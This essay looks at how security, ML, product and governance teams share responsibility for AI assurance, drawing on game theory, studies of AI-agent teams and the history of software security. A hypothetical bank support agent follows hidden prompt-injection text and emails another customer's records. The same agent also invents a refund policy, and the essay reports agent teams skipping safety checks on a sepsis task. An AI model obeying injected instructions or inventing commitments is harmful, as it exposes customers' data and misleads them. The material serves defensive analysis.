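# How security and machine learning teams divide responsibility for AI behavior

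## AI assurance and the teams that share it

AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system behaves acceptably, and acting when it does not. A bank does assurance when it tests its customer chatbot before launch, reads samples of the chatbot's answers afterwards, and switches it off if it starts leaking data. Security staff, machine learning engineers, the product team, and a central AI policy office usually each do part of this work. Often an outside company trained the model and controls part of the work too. When something goes wrong, each group can think, with some reason, that the job belonged to another.

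The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and has since spread to cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*. For AI, the British definition covers measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses the accounting sense to separate assurance from auditing. An accountant's audit checks a company's statements for accuracy, while assurance also examines the processes that produced them. For AI, an audit looks mainly at what a system does after launch and where it breaks the rules, whereas assurance covers the system's whole life and aims to improve it. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, the goal is for the people concerned to have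 enough confidence in the claim that the system will do what it should within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks.

All of these definitions emphasize evidence, but acting on it matters too, since a team can write an excellent test report that nobody has to act on. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, separates the two in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners whose title is the US government's new official term for AI. *Super Intelligence* reserves "assurance" for evidence that controls keep working. It puts who monitors a system and answers for it under "oversight", and containing and recovering from failures under "resilience". A dispute after an incident can depend on any of these, which is a reason to prefer the broader sense of "assurance" when asking who was responsible.

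### What each team controls

The security team protects a company's systems and data from attack, usually under a chief information security officer (CISO). It typically controls credentials, monitoring for intruders and the response to a breach. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives one of the more concrete divisions of labor. Under it, security teams set baseline safeguards for other engineers to build in, work out how an attacker might proceed, and do regular red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses.

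The ML team consists of the data scientists and engineers who train, adapt or select the model. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning operations and defenses against them, follows their work from collecting and cleaning data through training and testing to an approval gate, deployment and monitoring. If performance drops, the team returns to an earlier version. A company that rents its model skips many of the early steps. Its ML team chooses the model, writes the standing instructions (the prompt), connects the model to company documents, and tests the result.

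The product team decides what the AI feature does, who uses it and when it ships. The governance office, often under a chief AI officer, sets AI policy and approves uses.

The supplier controls the training data and the model, and usually decides when a rented model is updated. Its customers see little of this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, warns banks that a vendor might not share the code, data or methods behind a product. Banks can still negotiate their contracts, and IMDA suggests terms on security, performance and data protection. Where the supplier offers too little logging or access control, IMDA suggests limiting how the agent is used.

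Real organizations don't separate these roles cleanly. IMDA itself counts AI engineers as part of the product team. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, divides responsibility for a report-drafting system among four parties, none of which is called a security team or an ML team. An internal "AI Factory" builds the system, writes its prompts, picks its models and monitors it. A "use case owner" answers for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, and the staff who use the drafts must check them.

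### One bank agent, two failures

Suppose a bank runs a support agent on a rented model. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools, and this one can search the bank's help pages, look up customer records and send email.

An attacker might write to a bank's customer support and include text that a human reader would not see. The text tells the AI agent handling the message to fetch another customer's records and send them to an outside address, and the agent does so. In this attack, called prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the attack works because a language model has no separate channels for commands and data. The model receives the bank's instructions and the attacker's message as one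 stretch of text and predicts what comes next.

In the no-attack version, a customer asks whether the bank refunds a certain fee. The help pages do not cover it. The agent falsely replies that the bank refunds such fees within 60 days. Nobody has broken in, and the agent has not misused any tools.

| | Attack: another customer's records go out | No attack: an invented refund policy |
|---|---|---|
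| Who could have prevented it | Product team, by launching without free-form email. Security team, by insisting on an access rule that ties each conversation to one customer's records. ML team and supplier, by making the model harder to fool. Governance office, by refusing the use. | Product team, by passing refund questions to a person or having the agent quote approved text. ML team, by testing questions that the help pages do not answer. Supplier, by training the model to admit ignorance more often. Governance office, by requiring human review of promises about money. |
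| Who could have noticed it | Security team, from records of the agent's tool use, if the builders kept them. | Product team, from complaints. ML team, by checking sampled answers against written policy. Security team, hardly at all. |
| Who could have repaired it | Security team, by cutting off the agent's email at once. Product and ML teams, by narrowing its permissions. Supplier, perhaps, in a later version. | Product team, by correcting the help pages and deciding with the lawyers whether to honor the promise. ML team, by changing the prompt. Supplier, perhaps, in a later version. |

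The entries in the attack column differ a good deal in strength. Training a model to resist hidden instructions, or marking outside text as untrusted, makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. David C puts more trust in ordinary software that limits what the system can do whatever the model produces, and cites the rule that while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the bank's records, because the stranger has none. IMDA likewise prefers blocking a tool outright to telling the agent not to use it. Such limits remove features, so the security team may know the remedy and still need the product team's consent to apply it.

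Access limits don't help in the refund case, because an agent with no tools can still misstate a policy. Security detection methods also work poorly here. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries, but a wrong answer about refunds doesn't produce failed tool calls.

I doubt that attacks belong only to security and everything else to the builders, even in this small example.

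If the agent had mailed out the wrong customer's file by mistake rather than because of hidden text, the harm would have been the same, and the same access rule would have prevented it.

US regulators have not settled how banks should divide responsibility for AI behavior, so each bank still has to choose its own arrangement. The Federal Reserve's guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The OCC's November framework does cover customer service agents, and suggests ranking them by the consequences of failure, how much authority they have and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. But it treats AI as adding to existing kinds of risk rather than as a separate category, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework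 sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

### Why a model's behavior fits old job boundaries badly

Faults in ordinary software often have a clear owner. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers learned to prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the database from treating the input as a command. A security tester could report the flaw, a developer could fix it, and both could tell when it was fixed. David C thinks prompt injection may never get a comparable fix. Some risk remains after every defense, and somebody has to decide whether the organization can accept it. Neither the tester nor the developer normally has the authority to decide that.

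One difficulty is that a model's behavior is statistical. If tests show the agent inventing a policy in one refund conversation out of 500, the ML team may consider that a good score while the bank's lawyers find it alarming, and nobody is responsible for deciding what rate is acceptable. The failure may also be hard to reproduce. Many systems pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer the next time, leaving an engineer with little to work on. The only evidence may then be the transcript, if someone paid to store it.

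Several teams may also be able to fix the same AI behavior. A programmer can change the code around the model, the ML team can retrain the model, and a product manager can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, possibly undoing behavior that the ML team tested the week before. The latest version of IMDA's guidance adds advice on managing changes because small ones can have outsized effects in complex systems. If a supplier owns the model, the bank can retrain it only as far as the supplier allows and may struggle to find out what changed. Outside assurance firms have a similar problem with their clients. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that these firms name poor access to information, partly due to commercial confidentiality, as a barrier.

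Banks have relevant experience because they have long used statistical models for credit and fraud. US guidance on the risks of such models goes back to 2011, and the current version calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the builders and have enough influence to get things changed. That idea seems to carry over well to agents. It is less certain whether the rest of the guidance does, since the Federal Reserve defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which poorly describes an agent that answers customers and sends email.

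### Five things that "ownership" can mean

Owning AI risk can mean any of five things: the authority to stop a release, the duty to test, the budget, the response to incidents, or the blame. These may each belong to a different team. At the imaginary bank, the head of product can stop the launch, the ML team has to run the tests, the chief information officer pays for them, the security team responds to incidents at any hour, and the CISO explains the leak to the board.

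Erwin (2026), in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, objects to this pattern from experience as CISO of the cloud company Fastly. Companies make one executive responsible for the outcome, while others control the people, budgets, systems and decisions that produce it. Even when a conventional attack floods a website with traffic, the engineers may do the actual defending. Erwin wants boards to ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with a known risk, and who accepted the risk if the company put off the work. The experts in TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) similarly want a CISO's authority to match the accountability. CISOs have an obvious interest in this argument, but it applies just as well to an ML team that must run tests and cannot delay a launch, or to a governance office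 that approves uses and has no money to check on them later.

A common remedy is to write down who is responsible for what. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells such advice, recommends a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant use of AI, plus a map of who may approve, pause or restrict it. Kim and colleagues go further with a matrix that lists each party's responsibilities at each stage of a system's life, from the first proposal to monitoring. They tried their method on two real systems and interviewed six experts, who gave it early support. These results provide some evidence that the method finds problems, but very little about whether a written matrix changes what teams do under pressure.

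### Four arrangements

A company can combine the five parts in many ways. Four broad arrangements come up repeatedly, and each has a respectable case.

If the security team owns AI assurance, the CISO answers for every kind of AI failure, including the refund case. Security staff already watch systems around the clock and rehearse for emergencies, and an agent with access to customer records is another powerful account to watch. Deloitte argues for a more limited role, in which the CISO coordinates AI risk across the company and leaves business outcomes to their owners.

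When the builders own AI assurance, the product and ML teams do the work, and security staff supply standards and advice. This resembles DevSecOps, the practice of making security a shared and largely automated part of building and running software. The product and ML teams write the prompt, choose the tools and set the launch date, so they can change the agent's behavior faster than anyone else. If they also answer for its failures, they have a reason to look for them before launch.

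A governance office can own AI assurance across the whole company. This arrangement is more common at large companies. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that a chief AI officer or head of AI is the most common accountable executive only at companies with revenues of $10 billion or more, where 22% give that executive the responsibility. Teams racing to ship a product are poor judges of it, and a central office has no launch date to meet. It can also hold every use of AI to one standard, as the drug company MSD does by reviewing agents more heavily the more freedom they have.

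In the shared arrangement, specialists in security or model testing sit inside the product teams while keeping a link to their home department. Preventing either of the bank's failures required knowledge from several teams, and a specialist who is present when the builders choose the agent's tools can supply it while changes are still easy to make. Several teams can share the work and still have an accountable owner, the one person or team that must answer for the outcome.

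Evidence about how these arrangements turn out is scattered and mostly indirect. It includes theory about why shared duties go undone and the software industry's long experience of dividing ordinary security work. Researchers have interviewed engineers, security staff and product teams. Surveys show whom companies hold accountable, though some rely only on answers from CISOs. Incident reports describe what failed, and shared standards and tools show how the professions have tried to agree on common terms. The companies that train the most capable models have published their own rules, and some of their internal disputes have become public.

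## Theory: why shared duties go undone

Suppose nobody at the imaginary bank had tested the agent on refund questions that the help pages don't answer. The product manager assumed the ML team had covered them. The ML team tested what the product manager had asked for, the security team looked for attacks, and the governance office relied on everyone else's paperwork. Each omission is small and has an explanation, but together they let the agent make a false promise to a customer.

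*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) named the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were treating bugs as a fact of life, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) revisits all four for machine learning. The excuse about bugs has probably become stronger since 1996, because any single failure can pass as part of a model's normal error rate.

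Thompson thinks these excuses are weak. "Someone else would have done it anyway" would excuse everyone involved. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) also rejects most pleas of ignorance from executives, because they are responsible if they knew that mistakes of that kind were likely. The bank's head of product could not have predicted that the chatbot would invent a 60-day refund policy, but could have known that chatbots invent things. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) also think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that, in principle, there can be outcomes for which no one is responsible.

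Even so, Thompson concedes that the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's faults, and proposes naming overseers in advance to watch how the organization works and make or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame, however many people contributed to the failure.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Blame comes after the harm, but *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyzes a game that helps explain why a group might skip a check beforehand, even when every member would rather do it themselves than see it left undone.

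Suppose N teams could each run the refund test. Running it takes staff time worth K. One test is enough for everybody, but if nobody runs it, every team loses U, which is larger than K. A team is therefore better off running the test only if it expects that no other team will.

Since the teams are alike, suppose each skips the test with the same probability, q. A team that tests pays K for certain. A team that skips loses U only if the other N − 1 teams also skip, so its expected loss is U × q^(N−1). If one of these were smaller, every team would choose it, so the situation is stable only when they are equal:

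K = U × q^(N−1), and therefore q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).

Game theorists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium. The probability that all N teams skip is q^N, which equals (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). If the test costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the results are:

| Number of teams | Chance that a given team skips | Chance that nobody tests | Average number of teams that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
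| 3 | 32% | 3.2% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 46% | 4.6% | 2.1 |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 10% | 2.3 |

Adding teams makes it more likely that no team runs the test, because each relies more on the others. The teams also waste effort, since about two of them run the test when only one needs to. Sharing the duty doesn't lower any team's expected loss, which is exactly K, the same as if that team always ran the test.

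U includes only the teams' own losses. If most of the harm falls on customers, U might be just twice K. Two teams would then both skip testing 25% of the time, and four teams would all skip it about 40% of the time. If U is less than K, no team tests.

The derivation needs some strong assumptions. The teams choose once, simultaneously and without talking. Each would spend the same effort on the test and lose the same amount if nobody ran it. They care about nothing else, and all know that the test needs doing. Most of these assumptions fail in companies. An ML team with its test software already running can check refund answers with far less work than a governance office can, and the teams can talk to each other before deciding. The last assumption may matter most, because the game doesn't cover a test that nobody thought of.

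Talking seems to help, even when it isn't binding. In *More than words*, Feldhaus and Stauf (2015) let one player send a message about whether they intended to volunteer. The message changed what both the sender and the receiver did, and the players wasted less.

Naming an owner helps more, because the game has other stable solutions in which one team always tests and the others never do. That team keeps testing because it knows that no other team will and that K is less than U. The teams only need a way to decide which one tests. Once they decide, their combined expected loss falls from N × K to K.

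The effect on safety is less clear, because the other teams now stop looking. If the owner forgets one test in twenty, a test goes undone 5% of the time, slightly more often than the 4.6% with four uncoordinated teams. In this model, naming an owner mainly avoids duplicated work, and it makes the bank safer only if the owner is reliable. An owner who is answerable for the outcome but lacks the staff or budget, as Erwin describes, may well be unreliable.

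### How people behave

Experiments have given little support to the prediction that larger groups are more likely to do nothing. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals in the laboratory volunteered less often in larger groups, but groups with no volunteer became rarer. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports an experiment in which people played the game once in groups of three to about 100. It found no steady relationship between group size and volunteering.

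A field experiment with over 2,000 online workers found that group size had no effect on willingness to volunteer. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, paid people to rate forum comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer to rate 30 more. If anyone in the group agreed, every member got a bonus of €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the group had 3, 30 or 300 members. The chance to free-ride did reduce volunteering, since 68% volunteered when the bonus depended only on their own choice. At a rate of 51%, a group of three would have no volunteer about 12% of the time, while a group of 30 would almost always have at least one.

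People who thought somebody else would volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the reverse of what the game predicts. The purpose of the work seems to matter too. When Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers in a follow-up that nobody would use the extra ratings, volunteering fell from 72% in groups of three to 55% in groups of 30. The same might happen at a company whose engineers regard safety tests as paperwork.

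People who share a check may also do it less carefully, so volunteering is only part of the problem. In the experiment in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system cross-checked it less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so two people together did no better than one. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, the loss disappeared and two people did better than one. There are few experiments of this kind. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* mentions two from aviation in which pairs were no better than individuals at noticing autopilot failures. For a company, these findings suggest recording who checked what rather than counting signatures.

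Programmers at Meta can ask a whole team to review a code change, which lets each member assume that a colleague will do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers et al., 2023) describes a randomized trial of adding a named reviewer to these requests. In the spring of 2023, Meta split 12,500 programmers into two halves. For one half, whenever a request was addressed only to a team, software added a person picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and reviewers did not spend noticeably less time on each change.

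This is good evidence that naming someone speeds up a shared duty, but Rigby and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers found more faults. Code at Meta also cannot go forward until somebody accepts it, so an author will notice if a change hasn't been reviewed. If a team forgets to test refund questions, the agent still launches on schedule, and nothing alerts the team to the missing test.

### Knowledge against independence

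The bank also has to choose whom to name. Thompson wants overseers who are both knowledgeable and independent, but points out that these requirements conflict because "knowing more may require depending more." People learn how an organization really works by spending years inside it and making friends there.

Suppose, for illustration, that the bank's agent has 100 faults. The builders find 80 but report only half of them, because each report could delay a launch they have promised, so 40 faults reach someone who can act. Outside testers know the system less well and find only 40, but they report 90% of them, or 36. Their higher reporting rate nearly makes up for finding half as many faults.

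If builders and outside testers miss faults independently, both will miss 0.60 × 0.64, or about 38%, of the faults, and together they will catch about 62 of the 100. They will catch fewer if they share blind spots, which seems likely when the outsiders work from the builders' documents. The total could be as low as 40, if all 36 of the outsiders' reports repeat the builders', or as high as 76, if all 36 are faults the builders kept quiet about. Outside testers are therefore most useful where the builders have a reason not to report faults.

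Another option is to get the builders to report more of what they find. By the same arithmetic, if they reported 90% of it, they would record 72 faults on their own, more than both groups record together at the original rates if their misses are independent. A bank might move toward that rate by making it safe for engineers to delay a launch. However, nobody knows the real reporting rates, and builders who have grown used to a behavior may no longer recognize it as a fault.

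Many companies try to combine knowledge and independence through the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line delivers the product and manages its risks. The second line gives the first expert help with those risks, and monitors and challenges how it manages them. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board rather than to management.

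At the bank, the product and ML teams belong to the first line and the governance office to the second. The security team seems to belong to both. The IIA lists information security among the second line's concerns, but the bank's security staff also manage its credentials and cut off the agent's email in an emergency, which looks like first-line work. The IIA allows one team to hold both roles, but warns that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. Internal auditors protect their independence by staying out of management decisions and declining to vouch for work they were recently responsible for. By that standard, security staff who designed the agent's access rule could not give the board an independent opinion of it.

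The IIA expects auditors to stay in regular contact with the business so that they understand it. This is sensible, but it brings back Thompson's conflict, particularly when the auditors know little about language models and have to learn from the people they audit.

Critics of the earlier version, the "three lines of defense", mostly found it too rigid. Compliance Week's *Comparing the IIA's new 'Three Lines Model' to the old one* credits the revision with encouraging collaboration in a way the old model did not. Zack, in *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, welcomes the acknowledgment that the boundaries between lines can blur. But blurred boundaries make it harder to tell who should have run the refund test.

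The volunteer's dilemma suggests a different objection, that each line may be less careful because it expects another to catch the fault. The IIA partly answers this by saying that managing risk always remains part of the first line's job. At the bank, that leaves either the product team or the ML team responsible, and somebody still has to decide which.

### An experiment with teams of AI agents

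Researchers can use AI agents to test arrangements that no company would try on its staff. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The groups did better on business goals and worse on ethical ones. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause and for remedies, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

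In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss. Either a single agent did all the work, or a project manager agent split it among eight coder agents that could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

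With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five and one for the two weaker models. The ranking changed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's record on another task.

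The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's files, and have the project manager write a safety specification for everyone. Averaged over the models, this raised the teams' safety score by 32 points on the sepsis task and 8.5 on the news task. Appointing a lead without the specification raised the score by 26 points on sepsis but only 1.5 on news, too little to distinguish from chance.

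Review did not reliably help, whether it came from separate reviewers, fellow coders or the project manager, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety did not close the gap on that task, and neither did telling coders to pass their concerns to the project manager, who could read the files but not edit them.

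Transcripts from the sepsis task suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. These behaviors statistically account for 84% of the single agent's advantage on that task, but only 16% on the news task, which could be chance. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that the 84% does not prove the behaviors caused the advantage, because they assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviors.

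People differ from these agents in ways that could change the result in either direction. An engineer may fear blame, want a promotion, or ask another team in person. The comparison with a single agent is also artificial for a bank, where no one person could build the whole system.

Still, the agents left the work undone even though they had no bonus to protect and nothing to gain from free riding. Dividing a job into narrow assignments may be enough to cause the omission, without the selfishness in the volunteer's dilemma. Engineers in interviews also describe passing responsibility on to others, so the pattern is at least familiar among humans.

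The experiment is best treated as a source of ideas for human teams to try. One is to give a single person the duty to check the whole system, the power to change other people's work, and a written standard to check against. A company with dozens of AI products could test this by appointing such a person for a randomly chosen half of them and comparing how many faults customers later report in each half.

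## History: how software companies divided security work

Software companies had a similar dispute over ordinary security flaws, and they have spent about 25 years trying different solutions. In the oldest arrangement, developers wrote a program and a separate security team checked it shortly before release. If the security team found a flaw, it had to ask for a delay, and the developers had to rework a product they thought they had finished. Puppet's *2019 State of DevOps Report*, funded by companies that sell software tools, describes a common response in which the company ships the product with the flaw, intends to fix it in the next version, and sometimes forgets.

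Late fixes also cost more. Puppet repeats an IBM estimate that fixing a fault in a live product costs 100 times as much as fixing it at the design stage. Puppet doesn't give the data behind that estimate, so the exact multiple is less reliable than the general claim.

### Code Red and the two-month halt

In July 2001, the Code Red worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) spread through Microsoft's web server software by exploiting a mistake in a single line of code that ran by default. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), in January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months, paired security experts with developers, and assigned them to fix every known security bug.

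*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) mentions that well before 2002 Microsoft already had a team working to reduce flaws in Windows and help product teams with security. The halt added time and an order from the company's leadership that new features could wait. Lipner and Howard, who both worked on security at Microsoft, think the effort would have been much harder without active support from senior management. This is only one company's experience in one crisis, but it is evidence against the idea that hiring specialists is enough.

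Microsoft turned the emergency effort into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which it launched in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. A product team starts by asking the central security team for an adviser, whom Microsoft calls a "security buddy", who stays with the project until release. At the design stage, the product team does threat modeling, which means working out what an attacker might want and how they could reach it. Developers then follow coding standards, scan their code for known kinds of mistakes, and feed the program malformed inputs to see whether it breaks (fuzzing). The central security team does a final review two to six months before the software is complete.

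Microsoft's product teams did most of the security work and remained responsible for it. The company kept the central security team small so that its members would teach and advise instead of fixing other people's code. The final review described the remaining risk to the product team and top management, rather than simply passing or failing the product. If reviewers found many flaws of one kind, the developers were supposed to return to the stage where those flaws should have been caught.

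The reviewers were independent of the product team but less independent of the process, because the same central team wrote the SDL's rules, supplied the advisers and judged the result.

### Whose figures, and what else explains them

Siva Kumar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, write that after the company introduced the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista and by 91% from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. They don't give the underlying counts.

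The Windows figure matches a count by Jeff Jones, a security strategist at Microsoft. ITBusiness.ca reported that Jones found 65 fixed and 54 unpatched flaws in XP's first year, and 36 fixed and 30 unpatched in Vista's. The total fell 45%, from 119 to 66. *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*, by Wilson, another Microsoft employee, lists three more fixed flaws for XP, which barely changes the result.

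Several things besides the SDL could have lowered Vista's count. People find more flaws in products they examine more closely, and SC Magazine's *Microsoft Vista safer in first year than other operating systems* quotes a skeptic who knew of no business or government body running Vista. XP came out in October 2001, so its first year included the two-month bug hunt, which may have exposed flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Wilson also reports that Microsoft released updates on 26 days in XP's first year and on only nine in Vista's, but part of that drop came from moving to a monthly schedule.

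The size of the drop also depends on what Microsoft counted and for how long. Windows Server 2003 was its first operating system built with large parts of the SDL process. Microsoft reported 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in Windows Server 2003's first year than in Windows 2000's first year. Over the first two and a half years, Microsoft counted 49 vulnerabilities, 42% fewer than the 84 for the previous version.

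Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) cites David Litchfield, an outside researcher who compared Microsoft's database with Oracle's. He credited the SDL for SQL Server's low number of flaws since 2002, because Microsoft used what it learned from each mistake to improve the process, while Oracle kept making the same basic mistakes. The 2002 date complicates the 91% figure, since SQL Server 2000 itself seems to have improved years before its successor came out.

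Another researcher, Dan Kaminsky, ran fuzzing tests on several versions of Microsoft Office. According to Steve Lipner, who ran the SDL effort, the tests found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and seven potential ones in Office 2010. This is better evidence than a count of reported flaws because one person searched each version. But Microsoft's developers were by then doing a lot of fuzzing themselves, so Office should have improved most on this kind of test. Datamation's *Stakes are high for Vista security* describes an early Vista flaw that the SDL's fuzzing should have caught, and that someone may have reported in XP years before.

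The evidence makes it likely that Microsoft's software became safer and that the SDL helped. It doesn't show how much the division of labor contributed, compared with better scanners, more training or more money. Lipner and Howard rank threat modeling first among the SDL's parts, but they base this only on the security team's opinion. In 2005 they also called it "premature" to make conclusive claims for the SDL as a whole.

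Some of the gain probably came from turning features off. In the two years after Windows Server 2003 came out, Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for its web server, the kind of product Code Red had attacked. That bulletin concerned a component customers had to install separately.

### When developers began running their own software

A security review that starts months before release suits a product that ships every few years, but it can't work for a website whose developers change it every day.

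Companies that ran websites also separated development from operations. Developers wrote the software and handed it to an operations team, who kept it running and took the call when it failed at night. Developers wanted to ship changes, but operations staff wanted fewer of them. Under DevOps, a movement that began around 2009, the people who write software share the job of running it. Taking the night calls themselves gives them a reason to write software that doesn't fail. Adoption was slow. The 2018 State of DevOps report, quoted in Superuser, describes teams that had started eight or nine years earlier and felt they were still at the beginning.

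DevSecOps applies the same idea to security. Each time a developer submits a change, software scans it for known flaws and can reject it. The developer learns about the mistake while they still remember the code, and nobody has to arrange a meeting or argue for a fix. Security staff write and tune these checks, help developers with threat modeling, and read code themselves only where a mistake would be especially damaging, such as in code that handles logins or encryption. Puppet describes security staff at the most advanced companies as mainly advisers.

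Many companies also appoint security champions, developers who act as their team's link to the security staff. Unlike Microsoft's security buddy, who belonged to the security team and visited the developers, a champion is primarily a developer and usually has features to deliver as well.

### The error budget

Google found a way to use arithmetic to settle conflicts between shipping and stability. Its site reliability engineers, software engineers whose job is to keep services running, start from the view that perfect reliability is the wrong goal for almost everything. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. For most other things, each further step toward 100% takes much more work than the last, and users hardly notice the improvement.

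Suppose a company decides that its website should work 99.9% of the time. Its error budget for 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, is then 43.2 minutes of downtime. If one bad release takes the site down for 20 minutes and another takes it down for 18, the budget has 5.2 minutes left. The developers may still release changes, but they have a strong reason to choose small, well-tested ones, because another bad release would use up the budget and stop further releases.

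Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team must halt nearly all changes and releases to a service that exceeds its error budget over four weeks. The policy describes the halt as permission to focus on reliability and states that it is not a punishment.

A budget lets engineers and developers argue once, about the target, before either side knows whose release it will block. After that, they only need to check how much of the budget is left. Without a budget, an engineer who wants to delay a release has to persuade its developers that it is too risky, and they know the release better and can usually think of a reason why it is safe.

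People can still avoid the rule, depending on how it is written. Google Cloud (2018) compares budgets that reset each calendar month with budgets that cover a fixed number of preceding days. Under a monthly budget, a team that overspends on day 1 cannot release for the rest of the month, while a team that overspends on day 28 may lose nothing because its next release was due the following month. Senior managers can also ignore the budget for an important launch, so Google Cloud wants the business to commit to the budget in advance.

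### A budget for AI behavior

The imaginary bank needs something like this to settle how often its agent may invent a refund policy. Google's *Implementing SLOs* (service level objectives, or targets such as the 99.9%) lists conditions that would also help the bank: everyone with a stake must approve the target, the people who have to meet it must agree that they can, and the organization must commit in writing to act on it.

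Suppose they settle on one invented policy per 1,000 refund conversations. With 20,000 such conversations a month, the budget is 20.

Unauthorized promises are much harder to measure than downtime. Software can detect whether a website is up, but somebody has to read a conversation to know whether the agent promised something the bank never authorized. If the ML team reads 500 conversations chosen at random and the true rate is four times the limit, there is still a 13% chance that it finds no unauthorized promises. To be 95% confident that the agent is within the limit, the team would have to read about 3,000 conversations and find none, which would take 100 hours at two minutes per conversation.

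Another model could read all 20,000. But if it flagged even 1% of the good conversations, it would raise about 200 false alarms a month, ten times the number of real failures the budget allows. The bank would have to decide which team pays someone to sort them.

The failures are also unequal. One minute of downtime is roughly as bad as another, but a false promise might cost the bank $5 or $5,000. Leaks of customer records, like pacemaker failures, are too serious for the bank to budget for any. An attacker who finds wording that works will also use it again, so last month's rate of successful attacks is a poor guide to next month's. The bank should rely on access rules to prevent leaks and keep the error budget for ordinary mistakes.

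Stopping releases may not help either. It works for a website because changes cause many of its outages. But the bank's agent may be inventing refund policies in the version customers already use, and a freeze would keep that version running. The bank's written policy would have to include returning to an earlier version, sending refund questions to a person, or switching the agent off.

### What surveys and interviews found

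Puppet's 2019 survey of 2,949 people is one of the larger attempts to find out whether sharing security work succeeds. Puppet sorted the respondents' companies into five levels by how far they had built security into software development.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff who report a lot of friction with other teams | 38% | 65% | 70% | 51% | 25% |
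| Other staff who report the same | 31% | 43% | 43% | 35% | 29% |
| All respondents who call security a major constraint on speed | 31% | 42% | 48% | 43% | 33% |

Friction is worst at the middle levels, and much worse for security staff. Puppet thinks this is because the teams rarely meet at level 1, start working together at levels 2 and 3, and get used to each other later. If so, a company that judged the change after its first year might abandon it just before it started to work.

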